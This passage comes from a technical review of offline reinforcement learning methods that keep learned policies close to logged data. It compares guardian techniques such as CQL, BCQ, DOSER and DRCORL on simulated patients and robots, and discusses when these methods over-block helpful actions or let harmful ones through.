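| The test patient's own simulated stays | 7.81 | 6.55 | 5.82 |
| Ten patients with similar dynamics | 7.74 | 7.57 | 7.00 |
| All 100 training patients | 9.34 | 6.98 | 7.06 |

Guarded CQL clearly beat DQN, but most of that advantage may come from CQL itself. Compared with CQL alone, the guardian helped most when the algorithm trained on five complete simulated stays of the test patient, which a hospital would not have for someone who has just arrived. With data from all 100 other patients, which is closer to a hospital's situation, guarded CQL had a slightly worse final score than CQL alone. But it kept lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, below the safety limit 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for CQL alone.

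Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 15 other held-out patients and only one training patient per group. Guarded CQL had the lowest final score at all three levels, but its advantage over CQL shrank from 0.92 points with the patient's own data to 0.21 with data from all 15 training patients. At that level, it also kept lactate safe only 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for CQL. Differences between patients were much larger than most of these gaps, so the tests provide only weak evidence that the guardian helps a new patient.

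No offline method beat the behaviour policy on sepsis. In the main test, where lower scores are better, the behaviour policy's final score was 5.16, compared with 5.82 for the best guarded policy. The behaviour policy was hard to beat because it had been trained on each test patient's simulator. In a second set of simulators, for patients with acute low blood pressure, guarded CQL trained on the patient's own data kept blood pressure above the lower limit 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for the corresponding behaviour policy. Wang and colleagues do not report results for unguarded CQL on that task, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the guardian.

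Wang and colleagues also measured whether the guardian kept policies near the data. For policies trained on a single patient's data, they calculated the distance from each state-action pair the policy visited to the nearest pair in the behaviour data, after putting all features on a common scale. DQN had the largest average distance and a long tail of very distant pairs, CQL was closer, and guarded CQL was closest. The guardian therefore kept policies closer to the data, which they argue helps explain the more stable results.

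But the data in this test came from a policy that was very good for that patient. Staying near the data meant staying near good treatment, so a shorter distance would tend to go with a better score even if extrapolation error had no effect. Hospital records mix good and bad decisions, so staying close to them doesn't have the same built-in benefit. A more informative test would generate the data with a mediocre behaviour policy and check whether guarded CQL still did better than CQL.

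The simulators are also only rough copies of the patients. Wang and colleagues fitted a simulator to one example patient's trajectory, and its normalised prediction error on that same trajectory was 0.314. On the usual definition, 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The model built from all training patients had an error of 0.846 for this patient. Wang and colleagues warn against treating good results in MedGym as direct evidence that a treatment policy works in a clinic.

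## Can familiar actions lead a policy into unfamiliar states?

An action-level check is applied to one step at a time, so it can pass every step of a treatment that no doctor has ever given. Suppose doctors raise a drug's dose by one level in 10 percent of their decisions, lower it by one level in 10 percent and leave it unchanged in the rest, whatever the current dose. A guardian that flags actions with a probability below 5 percent will never flag an increase, so a policy could raise the dose ten times in a row. The probability that the doctors would do this is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so a hospital's records will almost certainly not contain it.

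Ten increases in a row are a problem because they lead to a dose with no recorded outcomes, not because the sequence is improbable. Five increases alternating with five decreases are just as improbable, but they keep the dose within one level of where it started. Some patients could get to the higher dose more slowly, with pauses between increases, but if every patient starts at the same dose, a log of 20,000 stays with 18 decisions each has less than a 2 percent chance of containing anyone who reached it. The Q-values at that dose are guesses, and so is the guardian's estimate that doctors would raise the dose again 10 percent of the time.

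### A lucky record at the end of a chain

A shorter chain shows how this misleads the learner. Suppose 10,000 patients each go through five decisions, and doctors raise the dose in 10 percent of cases at each of the first four. On average, one patient gets all four increases. Of patients who reach that top dose, one in ten scores 10 and the rest score 0, for an average of 1, while everyone else scores 2. The data include one patient who reached the top dose, and that patient happened to score 10.

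Every dose increase passes the check. The fifth decision, made at the top dose, also passes because the only action recorded there has an estimated probability of 100 percent. The backup propagates the score of 10 to the first decision, so the policy raises the dose four times, and its true average score is 1 instead of 2.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument against BCQ and similar methods, because a threshold on p(a | s) ignores how rarely the log contains the state itself. SPIBB, which copies the behaviour policy where records are few, still includes values from rare state-action pairs in its backup. In the example, SPIBB would give the last increase a probability of only 10 percent, but it would choose the first three and earn 1.9. Estimating the behaviour policy from so few records can add to the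 error.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated both failures in two small artificial problems, one with two steps and one with ten. They ran each method 100 times per sample size. In the two-step problem, SPIBB found the best policy less often as the log grew, because larger logs began to include rare events with misleading outcomes. Only very large logs contained enough of these events to correct the error.

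### Filtering on the state and the action

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is a state-action check inside the backup:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max ζ(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′), with ζ = 1 if p̂(s′, a′) ≥ b and 0 otherwise

Here p̂ is the estimated probability of the pair and b is the threshold. If b is ten divided by the number of records, a pair needs at least ten records to keep its value. In the chain, the fourth increase has only one record, so its value becomes 0 and the policy earns 2. As with MOReL's halt state, a value of 0 is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative.

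Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that rarely leaves the filtered region. Earlier theory usually assumed that the log covers everything any policy might do, which is never true of hospital records. But their error bound includes a term proportional to 1 / (b√n), where n is the number of records and b is the minimum share of them that a state-action pair needs to pass the filter. If the minimum is fixed at ten records per pair, b shrinks as the log grows, and the term gets larger. The guarantee improves with more data only if the minimum number of records per pair rises faster than √n.

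For the hopping robot, Liu and colleagues kept BCQ's check on actions and added one on states. A variational autoencoder scored each next state's familiarity, and the backup excluded the least familiar 2 percent. Over five training runs, BCQ outperformed imitation at first, but its performance then collapsed, while the version with the state filter kept its gains.

Two objections in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews affect how much the result shows. One reviewer noted that BCQ scored about 1,000 here, compared with about 2,500 in the original BCQ study. Another argued that the state filter should hardly matter for this robot. Its movements are deterministic and the log contains whole trajectories, so a recorded next state should be about as common as the state before it.

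The second objection holds for a single step but not for a long sequence. In a deterministic world, an action with probability p leads to a state that is at least p times as common in the data as the one before. A check that requires p to be at least 5 percent therefore allows each state to be up to 20 times rarer than the last. These factors multiply over ten steps, as in the dose example. When outcomes are random, even a very common action can lead to a rare state in one step.

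### Is there a familiar way to continue?

OGSRL and GORMPO score the state along with the action, but a state-action pair that is well covered by the data can still lead to a state where no action is familiar. This happened to the car in the earlier example, which pulled out and could not finish overtaking.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, construct a case in which a density threshold fails even though the planner knows the true dynamics and the true density. In a small version, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and earns more the further right it moves at each step. The log contains these pairs:

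| Position | Recorded action | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | One step right | 1/8 each |
| 0, −1 and −2 | One step left | 1/8 each |
| −3 | Stay | 1/8 |
| 3 | 100 different actions | 1/800 each |

The agent plans three steps ahead and may use only pairs with a share of at least 1/8. Three steps to the right satisfy this rule, so it takes them. At position 3, every action has a share far below 1/8. Planning four steps ahead would avoid this trap, but Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning length, some dataset contains a trap just beyond the planned steps.

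A Lyapunov density model (LDM) replaces the density of a pair with the lowest density the agent will have to accept from then on, assuming it does its best to stay among familiar pairs. The model learns this through a backup much like that of Q-learning:

G(s, a) ← max{−log p(s, a), min G(s′, a′)}, with the minimum over all actions a′

A high G means that the agent will eventually have to take an unfamiliar step. Moving right from position 0 gives G a value of log 800, or about 6.7, while moving left gives log 8, or about 2.1, because the agent can stay at −3 forever. A limit of 2.1 therefore rules out the first step to the right. If the model is exact, an agent that stays within the limit will always have another action that keeps it there.

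The guarantee is weaker with a learned model. When the backup uses a discount factor, the guaranteed density falls over time even without other errors. With a factor of 0.9, a limit of 1/8 guarantees a density of only about 1/390 after ten steps.

Kang and colleagues tested the LDM on a hopping robot, a simulated moon lander and a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes. In all three, it achieved higher reward than a plain density limit, a limit on ensemble disagreement or no limit. The results depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose threshold the hopping robot fell over, and with a strict one it stayed near the data by standing still instead of hopping.

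Two details of the set-up favoured the LDM. All the controllers planned only one step ahead, so a plain density limit took no account of anything beyond that step. For the robot and the lander, the researchers also manually assigned a low density to the points where recorded episodes ended early, which gave the LDM information about failures during training. The LDM still did best in the glucose test, which used no such labels.

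### Steering back towards the data

These methods try to keep the policy out of unfamiliar states, but they help less once it is in one. Under Liu and colleagues' filter, every action in a rare state may have a value of 0, which gives no reason to prefer one treatment over another. A policy can't always avoid unfamiliar states, since a hospital can't turn patients away because their condition is rare, and a gust of wind can push a robot into a state it hasn't seen.

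Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, train a policy to return from such states. Their method, SCAS, takes a recorded state s, adds random noise to get an unfamiliar state ŝ, and uses a dynamics model M to predict where the policy's action would lead from there. It then penalises the distance between that prediction and the recorded next state s′:

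exp(α · (V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

V is the estimated value of a state. With α = 1, a recorded step that raises the value by 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. The weight matters because many familiar states are bad, and returning to them would not help.

SCAS also discourages unfamiliar actions, because these tend to lead away from the recorded next states. It is not a guardian in the strict sense, since it has no threshold and flags nothing. Mao and colleagues found that its Q-values were close to actual returns over 1,000 episodes, while the Q-values of the same learner without the correction diverged.

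On 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, SCAS scored a total of 810.1, compared with 735.4 for the best of eight other methods. The hopping robot accounts for 45 points of the 75-point difference. On six maze tasks, SCAS scored a total of 410.8, compared with 392.4 for implicit Q-learning. Mao and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which makes these results more convincing than scores tuned for each dataset. These tests did not include deliberate disturbances, but in a separate experiment that added noise to the policy's actions, SCAS lost less of its score than CQL and two other methods.

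In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan present DASP, a 2026 method that rewards the policy for actions whose predicted next state lies where data are dense, rather than aiming for a particular recorded state. They cap this reward, so the policy gains nothing by moving from a sufficiently familiar state to an even more common one. CORMPO's uncapped bonus did reward such moves.

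DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 robot datasets and SCAS averaged 76.3, but their scores on the mazes were almost the same, at 68.6 and 68.5. Jiang and colleagues used test scores to choose the weight of DASP's density term separately for each robot, so part of its lead may come from tuning.

They also tested recovery more directly by pushing the robots off course with external forces. The table gives results under the strongest push for DASP and OSR-10, an earlier correction method by two of the same researchers.

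| Robot | OSR-10, undisturbed | OSR-10, pushed | DASP, undisturbed | DASP, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 67.1 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 54.6 |
| Hopper | 105.5 | 94.7 | 108.6 | 89.5 |
| Walker2d | 102.0 | 88.6 | 108.6 | 89.1 |

DASP had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of robot and force, mostly because it scored higher before any disturbance. By the paper's percentages, it lost a smaller share of its score than OSR-10 in only two of the nine. Those percentages don't match DASP's undisturbed scores in the paper's main table, and recalculating from that table leaves only one. The results show that DASP is a strong policy overall, but not that it recovers better than the older OSR-10.

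### Models and densities where data are thin

SCAS and DASP both train their models on recorded steps, then use them to predict what happens from states that are not in the log. If the model wrongly predicts that a sharp dose reduction will bring an unusual patient back to a common state, the policy will learn to make that reduction, and the log contains no data to correct the error. Both methods predict only one step ahead, so errors at least don't build up over a rollout.

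Jiang and colleagues criticise SCAS for depending on an accurate dynamics model, but DASP also uses a learned model to predict the next state before scoring it. They compared the resulting scores with scores based on the true dynamics. For halfcheetah, actions from a well-trained policy scored 0.64 with the learned model and 0.61 with the true dynamics, while random actions scored 0.38 and 0.37. This is reassuring, but the starting states came from the dataset, and the model is most likely to fail in the unfamiliar states that DASP is meant to correct.

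An LDM can learn from recorded next states without a dynamics model, but its backup takes a minimum over all next actions, including unlogged ones. If the network wrongly predicts that one of these leads to familiar states, the minimum selects that error, just as the maximum in Q-learning selects an overestimate. The LDM is meant to check extrapolation error but is also prone to it, so Kang and colleagues add a reversed version of CQL's penalty.

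Checking the state and action together also requires estimating their joint density, which is harder than estimating the probability of an action. In the heart-pump task, a model of the behaviour policy only has to describe the pump level, while a joint model has to describe how all 73 inputs vary together. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a variational autoencoder could learn such a joint model in large environments with datasets of reasonable size. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem on the hopping robot by modelling states and actions separately.

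Their theorem is also very sensitive to errors in the density estimate. One term in the bound is 6 · C · ε / (1 − γ)³ times the largest possible return, where ε is the error in the estimate and C grows as the threshold b gets lower. Even with C = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, ε must be below 1/6,000 for this term to stay under the largest possible return. A lower threshold lets the policy use more of the log but requires a more accurate density estimate.

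## When does a guardian block actions that would have helped?

Blocking an action leads to a worse choice only if that action was better than every action left. If a guardian blocks the second-best dose, for example, the policy still picks the best one.

A guardian can do harm by flagging actions that the log supports, or by flagging unsupported actions that would work better than anything in the log. A better detector prevents only the first kind of false alarm.

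### Where blocking costs the most

Blocking does more harm when the recorded decisions are mediocre than when they come from experts, because expert decisions leave little room for improvement. If doctors give a poor drug to 95 percent of patients and an excellent one to 5 percent, discrete BCQ with τ = 0.3 blocks the excellent drug, even if thousands of records show that it works. The drug is chosen only about 0.05 times as often as the poor one, which is below the threshold of 0.3. In their paper on ANQ, a method that permits actions near logged ones, Mao and colleagues prove more generally that a policy whose action probabilities must stay close to the behaviour policy's cannot achieve a much higher return, even if the log contains the best action. Low weaning scores on the heart-pump data may have a similar cause, though no experiment has isolated it.

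Data from several sources can also conflict. A constraint that pulls the policy towards the average action can then favour a dose that nobody gives, as with the single bell curve described earlier. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* that such conflicts produce overly cautious or poor policies.

Small datasets and large numbers of inputs make supported actions look unsupported. Both increase the distance from a new patient to the nearest record.

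False alarms can be far more frequent for patients with a rare condition. In the earlier log with 50,000 records of a common condition and 20 of a rare one, a state-action check set to flag the least familiar 1 percent flags about 500 records. These may include all 20 records of the rare condition, even though those patients all received the standard drug. The false-alarm rate would then be 100 percent for them but still 1 percent overall.

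A guardian also blocks actions needlessly when its score treats noise in the outcomes as a sign of missing data. The drug in the earlier example lowers blood pressure by either 0 or 20 points at random, and 100 records are enough to estimate its average effect with a standard error of 1 point. But a penalty based on predicted noise, like MOPO's, is just as high after 10,000 records as after 100.

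### Why an untried action can be predictable

Suppose many patients received a dose of 4 or 6, but nobody received 5. If each extra unit changes the effect on blood pressure by at most 2 points, and a dose of 4 raises it by 10, then a dose of 5 raises it by between 8 and 12. A guardian that checks whether a dose appears in the data still flags 5. The range of possible effects widens further from the recorded doses. For a dose of 10, four units above the highest recorded one, it spans 16 points.

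In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) built an early method, DOGE, on this idea. They trained Q-networks on tasks where an agent moves along a line. The networks' errors tended to be low inside or near the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. When they deleted the records from two small areas of a maze, both close to recorded paths on the way to the goal, three leading offline methods failed.

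Their theorem says that a network's value for a new state-action pair differs from its value for the nearest recorded pair by at most

C · (√(m · d) + 2d)

where d is the distance between the two pairs, m is the smaller of their distances from zero, and C is a constant. The proof assumes idealised, infinitely wide networks. More importantly, it limits how much the network's output changes, not how far that output is from the truth. If a dose just above the recorded range is toxic, the network may still give it nearly the same value as its harmless neighbour.

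DOGE trains a second network to estimate an action's average distance from the logged actions, and limits this distance on average over the policy's choices. If half the doctors give a dose of 2 and half give 8, the average distance is 3 for every dose from 2 to 8, so DOGE treats all these doses as equally familiar. That may be sensible for a drug whose effect varies smoothly with dose. But if recorded drivers steer left or right around an obstacle, the actions between theirs include driving straight into it.

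### Allowing actions near the data

ANQ measures the distance to individual logged actions instead. Its backup takes the maximum over all actions within a certain radius of a logged one, and the radius depends on how good the logged action was:

radius = ε · exp(−α · A(s, a))

A is the advantage, the amount by which the action's Q-value exceeds the estimated value of the state. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of −1 gets a radius of about 2.7ε, and one with an advantage of +1 gets about 0.37ε. The policy can search widely around poor actions but must stay close to good ones. This also allows the most extrapolation around the worst treatments. If the recorded action was an overdose, the radius allows the policy to increase the dose by as much as it could reduce it.

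ANQ scored a total of 1,194.5 on 15 walking and running datasets, compared with 1,139.9 for SPOT, which keeps the policy within an estimate of the support. On six mazes, ANQ scored 441.6, compared with 392.4 for implicit Q-learning. ANQ's lead generally grew when Mao and colleagues deleted more of the maze records or mixed more random behaviour into expert data. Its scores fell when the neighbourhoods were too small, and its value estimates diverged in some runs when they were too large.

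Mao and colleagues also prove that, with enough records of a given state, the neighbourhoods approximate the true support. Halving the radius multiplies the required number of records by roughly 2ᵈ, where d is the number of components in an action. This factor is 4 for the two sepsis doses and about a million for a robot with 20 motors. Detailed patient states also rarely repeat, which is a problem for visit counts too.

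Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, leave the backup unchanged and train the Q-network on actions near the logged ones. Their method, SQOG, adds random noise to a logged action and pulls the noisy action's value towards the original's. This corrects values that are far too high or too low, but the target is the logged action's value even when the untried action is better. If logged doses of 4 and 6 are each worth 10 and an untried dose of 5 is worth 12, the target for 5 is still 10.

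Yao and colleagues compared Q-values with true returns for a simulated double pendulum, in the two states that appeared most often in the data. In both states, the data did not support the best action, which lay in a gap between recorded actions in one state and just beyond them in the other. TD3+BC, a standard method that imitates recorded actions while maximising Q-values, misjudged the values in these regions, but SQOG was accurate in most cases. Two states are a small sample, but the test directly confirms that a support check can exclude the best action.

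Across 12 walking and running datasets, SQOG averaged 70.7 and TD3+BC averaged 58.2. On small datasets of human demonstrations for a robot hand with many motors, Yao and colleagues report that SQOG scored 80.0 on turning a pen but at most 1.4 on each of three other tasks: opening a door, hammering and moving an object.

### DOSER's selective rule

Distance from the data doesn't indicate whether an unfamiliar action is good. DOSER, the method of Wang and colleagues with the diffusion detector, therefore predicts what a flagged action would lead to:

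1. A dynamics model predicts the next state.
2. The second diffusion model, trained on states alone, checks whether the data cover that state.
3. DOSER samples ten actions from its model of the behaviour policy, picks the one with the highest Q-value and predicts its next state too.
4. If the flagged action leads to an uncovered state, or to one with a lower value than the best supported action does, DOSER labels it harmful and pushes its Q-value towards the lowest possible return.
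5. Otherwise DOSER labels it beneficial and pulls its Q-value towards a target:

0.9 × (Q-value of the best supported action + value of the flagged action's next state − value of the supported action's next state)

Suppose the best supported action has a Q-value of 50 and leads to a state worth 48, while the flagged action leads to a state worth 53. The rule adds the difference of 5 to 50 and multiplies by 0.9, so the flagged action's target is 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, slightly below the supported action's 50. Unless the flagged action's next state is worth at least 5.6 more than the supported action's, the rule ranks the flagged action lower, even if it is promising. Wang and colleagues tried a factor of 1 instead of 0.9 and found slightly worse results on one dataset, which they attributed to overestimation.

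The rule also ignores the immediate reward. An action such as an abrupt change in pump level would still count as beneficial if it led to a slightly better state despite a large immediate penalty.

### What uniform penalties cost

To measure how much over-blocking hurts performance, Wang and colleagues trained two reduced versions of DOSER with otherwise identical settings. One penalised every flagged action, and the other penalised only the harmful ones but gave no bonus. The table shows each version's average results over three datasets per robot.

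| Robot | Penalise all flagged actions | Penalise only harmful ones | Full DOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| Hopper | 104.9 | 104.6 | 106.6 |
| Walker2d | 96.8 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| All nine datasets | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.2 |

Uniform penalties lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. Sparing the beneficial actions recovered 0.5 points, all on halfcheetah, and the bonus added 1.1. Almost half of the bonus's contribution came from one hopper dataset, where the version without the bonus did poorly.

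The largest gain, from 58.8 to 63.0, was on the halfcheetah dataset with the most varied and least expert behaviour. On the dataset that included expert records, the gain was only 1.3 points. Actions labelled beneficial clearly outnumbered those labelled harmful on the two halfcheetah datasets without expert records, while the two groups were about equal on the third. These results fit the idea that over-blocking hurts performance most when the recorded decisions leave room for improvement.

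Tests on halfcheetah supported Wang and colleagues' practice of setting a stricter threshold and a stronger penalty for narrow data than for varied data. A hospital cannot tune these settings by trial and error, so it would have to judge in advance how narrow and how good its records are.

### Sorting actions by their advantage

Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar comparison without a detector. Their method, ADAC, samples 25 actions from a model of the behaviour policy and predicts the value of the state each leads to. It then subtracts a chosen quantile κ of these values from the value predicted for the policy's own action. The difference enters the backup as a bonus if it is positive or a penalty if it is negative. Unlike DOSER's rule, this formula doesn't check whether the data cover the predicted state.

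Chen and colleagues tested ADAC in a maze where the only reward came at the goal. All 853 recorded routes reached the goal, but none took fewer than 175 steps. The direct route takes about 142, and many of ADAC's routes followed it. DQL, which they describe as ADAC without the advantage term, mostly kept to the three recorded corridors. This shows that a learned policy can find a better route outside the data, at least when movement is smooth and easy to predict.

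On six larger mazes from D4RL, ADAC averaged 80.6 and DQL averaged 69.6. Low values of κ, which favour untried actions, worked best in the mazes, while a stricter value of 0.75 did better on walking and running tasks.

Strict blocking compares well on the nine walking and running datasets that these studies share:

| Method | Treatment of unfamiliar actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE | Limits average distance from logged actions | 81.0 |
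| SQOG | Copies values from nearby logged actions | 87.7 |
| ANQ | Allows actions within a radius | 89.8 |
| ADAC | Adjusts values by predicted next state | 91.2 |
| DOSER, uniform penalties | Penalises all flagged actions | 91.6 |
| DOSER, full | Penalises or rewards flagged actions | 93.2 |

Penalising every action flagged by a good detector scored at least as well as four methods designed to be less restrictive. The studies used different training and tuning, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, blocking helpful actions doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on these tasks. It may matter more in mazes, where a policy has to improve on poor routes, but Wang and colleagues did not test DOSER on those.

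### Can learned models judge unfamiliar actions?

The argument for strict blocking is that guardians are needed because learned values and dynamics models are unreliable for actions missing from the logged data. Allowing such an action because those same models predict a good outcome seems to defeat the guardian's purpose.

The objection is weaker for the state values than for the dynamics. DOSER and ADAC both learn state values from logged steps, without evaluating unlogged actions, and DOSER relies on those values only where the data cover the state. Chen and colleagues likewise argue in the revised abstract of the ADAC paper that state values are generally more reliable than Q-values.

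State values can still be too high when outcomes are random. Both methods use the unequal weighting of implicit Q-learning, which gives more weight to high outcomes whether they came from a good action or from luck. If a treatment leads equally often to an outcome worth 10 or 0, the state's estimated value at τ = 0.9 is 9 instead of 5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that τ between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best.

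The objection applies fully to the dynamics model, which must predict the result of an action nobody has taken. If it wrongly predicts a common, healthy state, a harmful action can pass, as with GORMPO's guardian, and in DOSER the action may even earn a bonus. When Wang and colleagues swapped in dynamics models from early in training, scores fell on both datasets they tried. On one, a poorly trained model could make selective penalties worse than uniform ones.

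They also tried labelling an action harmful whenever five dynamics models' predictions of its result differed widely. This affected fewer than 5 percent of actions and did not noticeably improve results. They take this as a sign that the dynamics model already generalises well, but the five models could also have made the same mistakes. The higher Q-values of "beneficial" actions don't show which explanation is right, because DOSER's training pushes the Q-values of beneficial and harmful actions apart.

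Returns measured in the simulator are better evidence against the objection. If most of DOSER's labels were wrong, rewarding the "beneficial" actions instead of penalizing them should have lowered its scores. Likewise, ADAC should not have found the direct route through the maze if most of its judgments were wrong. But this evidence comes from simulated robots and mazes, which follow regular physical laws and where failed trials harm nobody.

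How accurate the labels need to be depends on how much a right label gains and a wrong one loses. If sparing a beneficial action gains 1 point and sparing a harmful one loses 1, the "beneficial" label has to be right more than half the time. If the loss is 10 points, it has to be right more than 10 times out of 11. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their label was right, although they could have measured it by trying the flagged actions in the simulator.

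## When does a guardian let harmful actions through?

A guardian can pass a harmful action because the data support it, or because its detector fails to notice that they don't. (A series of familiar steps can also lead to an unfamiliar dose, as in the earlier example of ten increases in a row.)

### Harm that the data contain

In the simplest case, a guardian lets harmful actions through because the log itself is full of them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced DRCORL, an offline method that limits harm separately from unfamiliarity. An earlier version of the paper, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), reports how much harm a policy does if it only copies the log. In these tests, four simulated robots had to run without going too fast. On a harm scale where 1 was the permitted limit, the copying policies scored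 4.4, 5.4, 12.1 and 19.0. Because these policies tried to do only what the log contained, even a guardian that detected unfamiliar actions perfectly would have had little to flag.

A theorem in the same paper bounds the policy's total cost by the behaviour policy's total cost plus an extra term. If the behaviour policy is unsafe, the theorem permits the learned policy to be equally unsafe. The main part of the extra term is

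c_max · √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

where c_max is the highest cost per step and ε limits how far the two policies may differ. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, no policy's total cost can exceed 100, but this term alone exceeds 100 unless ε is below 0.00005. Staying close to the data therefore guarantees very little about safety, even when the data are safe.

A safe action can also become harmful after the hospital collects its data, as in the earlier example of the new heart pump. The hospital could detect this change by comparing the dynamics model's predictions with what happens to new patients. Anyone who can alter the log can also make a harmful action look common.

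### A reason that nobody recorded

The hardest case is a treatment that was right for the patients who received it, but for a reason the records don't include. Suppose 1,000 heart-pump patients have identical recorded measurements, but half have strong hearts and half have weak ones. The doctors can use an ultrasound scan to tell them apart, but the dataset omits the scan.

| | Strong heart | Weak heart |
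|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Patients whose pump support the doctors lower | 450 | 50 |
| Stable if support is lowered | 96% | 40% |
| Stable if support is unchanged | 90% | 80% |

Of the 500 patients whose support is lowered, 452 (90.4 percent) stay stable, compared with 405 (81 percent) of the other 500. A learner trained only on these records rates lowering support as the better action and chooses it for every patient. Only 680 of the 1,000 patients would then stay stable, compared with 857 under the doctors.

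The guardian allows both actions, because each makes up half of the log. Even a policy that copied the doctors' action frequencies exactly would do worse than the doctors did. It would lower support for a random half of the patients, and about 765 would stay stable.

Adding the scan to the dataset would solve the problem, because the learner could then lower support only for patients with strong hearts. Under that policy, 880 patients would stay stable, more than under the doctors' own decisions.

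### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying near the data can still work well when the rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. For many of these policies, they deliberately made the rewards wrong by setting them all to zero, replacing them with random numbers or reversing their sign. On several datasets from the hopping robot, the policies trained on wrong rewards often beat both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and some beat policies trained on the true reward. The robots also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

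For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for each hop forward, the discount factor is 0.9, and recording stops when the robot falls. If the reward's sign is reversed, hopping forever is worth −10. But a cautious learner assigns a low value to whatever follows a fall, because the log contains no data after that point. If it assumes −2 per step, falling is worth about −20, so the policy keeps hopping.

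This works only because every recorded behavior other than hopping ends in a fall. If the log also included data from a robot that stood still and earned 0, standing still would be the best choice under the reversed reward.

The experiments fit this explanation. In most of the hopper and walker2d datasets, longer episodes had higher returns, so policies that avoided the end of the recorded data also performed well. Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation there. Wrong rewards also did more damage on hopper and walker2d datasets that mixed many behaviour policies, because these datasets contained both good and bad ways to stay within the data. The results also depended on the algorithm, and CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on walker2d.

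Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it receives while staying within the data. Their analysis covers MOReL and MOPO, although they did not test either. The reward hardly matters if every way of staying within the data is good, but if the data favour bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce a good policy.

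If a patient's record ends when doctors remove a heart pump, a cautious learner may treat removal as leading to an unfamiliar state and keep the patient on support. The designer can avoid this by marking successful removal as a good permanent state. In Tumay and colleagues' task, every episode lasts six hours, so episode length doesn't indicate which treatment is good.

### Removing harmful records

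Li and colleagues also used this caution as a simple safety method. They deleted every step with a safety cost from the recorded data for a set of robot tasks, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The policies did about as well as the best specialised safety method for each task, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. They describe these results as preliminary.

Deleting harmful steps from the dataset makes them unfamiliar, so a guardian trained on the rest could flag them. This requires someone to label the harm, and it works best when an action is always harmful in a given state. If a drug harms one patient in five at random, deleting the harmful outcomes would leave 80 percent of its records, all showing success, so the drug would still look familiar and would also look perfectly safe.

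### Limiting harm separately

DRCORL instead keeps the harmful records and learns from them. It trains a diffusion model to imitate the log and penalises the policy for departing from that model. This penalty has no threshold and doesn't flag actions, so it isn't a guardian in the strict sense. A separate group of Q-networks learns to predict future cost from the recorded costs.

Errors in predicted cost need extra care. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, but cost estimates must also show whether a policy stays below the limit. Guo and colleagues therefore compare the limit with a cautious estimate:

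average predicted cost + k · spread of the predictions

where k sets the degree of caution. During training, they also push up the predicted costs of the policy's own actions, much as CQL pushes down Q-values.

The policy then follows one of three rules:

- If the estimated cost is well below the limit, it increases reward.
- If the cost is well above the limit, it reduces cost.
- Near the limit, it averages the two update directions, after removing from each any part that works against the other.

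For example, suppose the best direction for reward is (1, 0) and the best direction for safety is (−1, 1). Removing the part of each direction that conflicts with the other gives (0.5, 0.5) for reward and (0, 1) for safety. A small enough step along their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both reward and safety.

The table compares DRCORL with three other methods from the earlier version of the paper. Each entry gives the reward, then the cost. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded episode, a reward of 1 matches the best, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit.

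| Robot | Imitation | BCQ with a cost penalty | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 4.36 | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Halfcheetah | 0.98 / 19.04 | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.71 / 14.7 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.78 / 5.38 | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

DRCORL was the only method of the seven in the full comparison to meet the cost limit on all four robots. Its reward was between 0.04 and 0.12 lower than that of imitation. BCQ combined a support constraint with a cost penalty, but its cost on halfcheetah was 64 times the limit, so the two together are not always enough. The results table does not report variation between training runs, so it is unclear how reliably DRCORL would stay below the limit on ant, where its cost was 0.89.

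*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cost constraint that works with any offline algorithm, so a designer could in principle add it to a learner that already has a guardian. OGSRL's limits on oxygen saturation and urine output serve a similar purpose.

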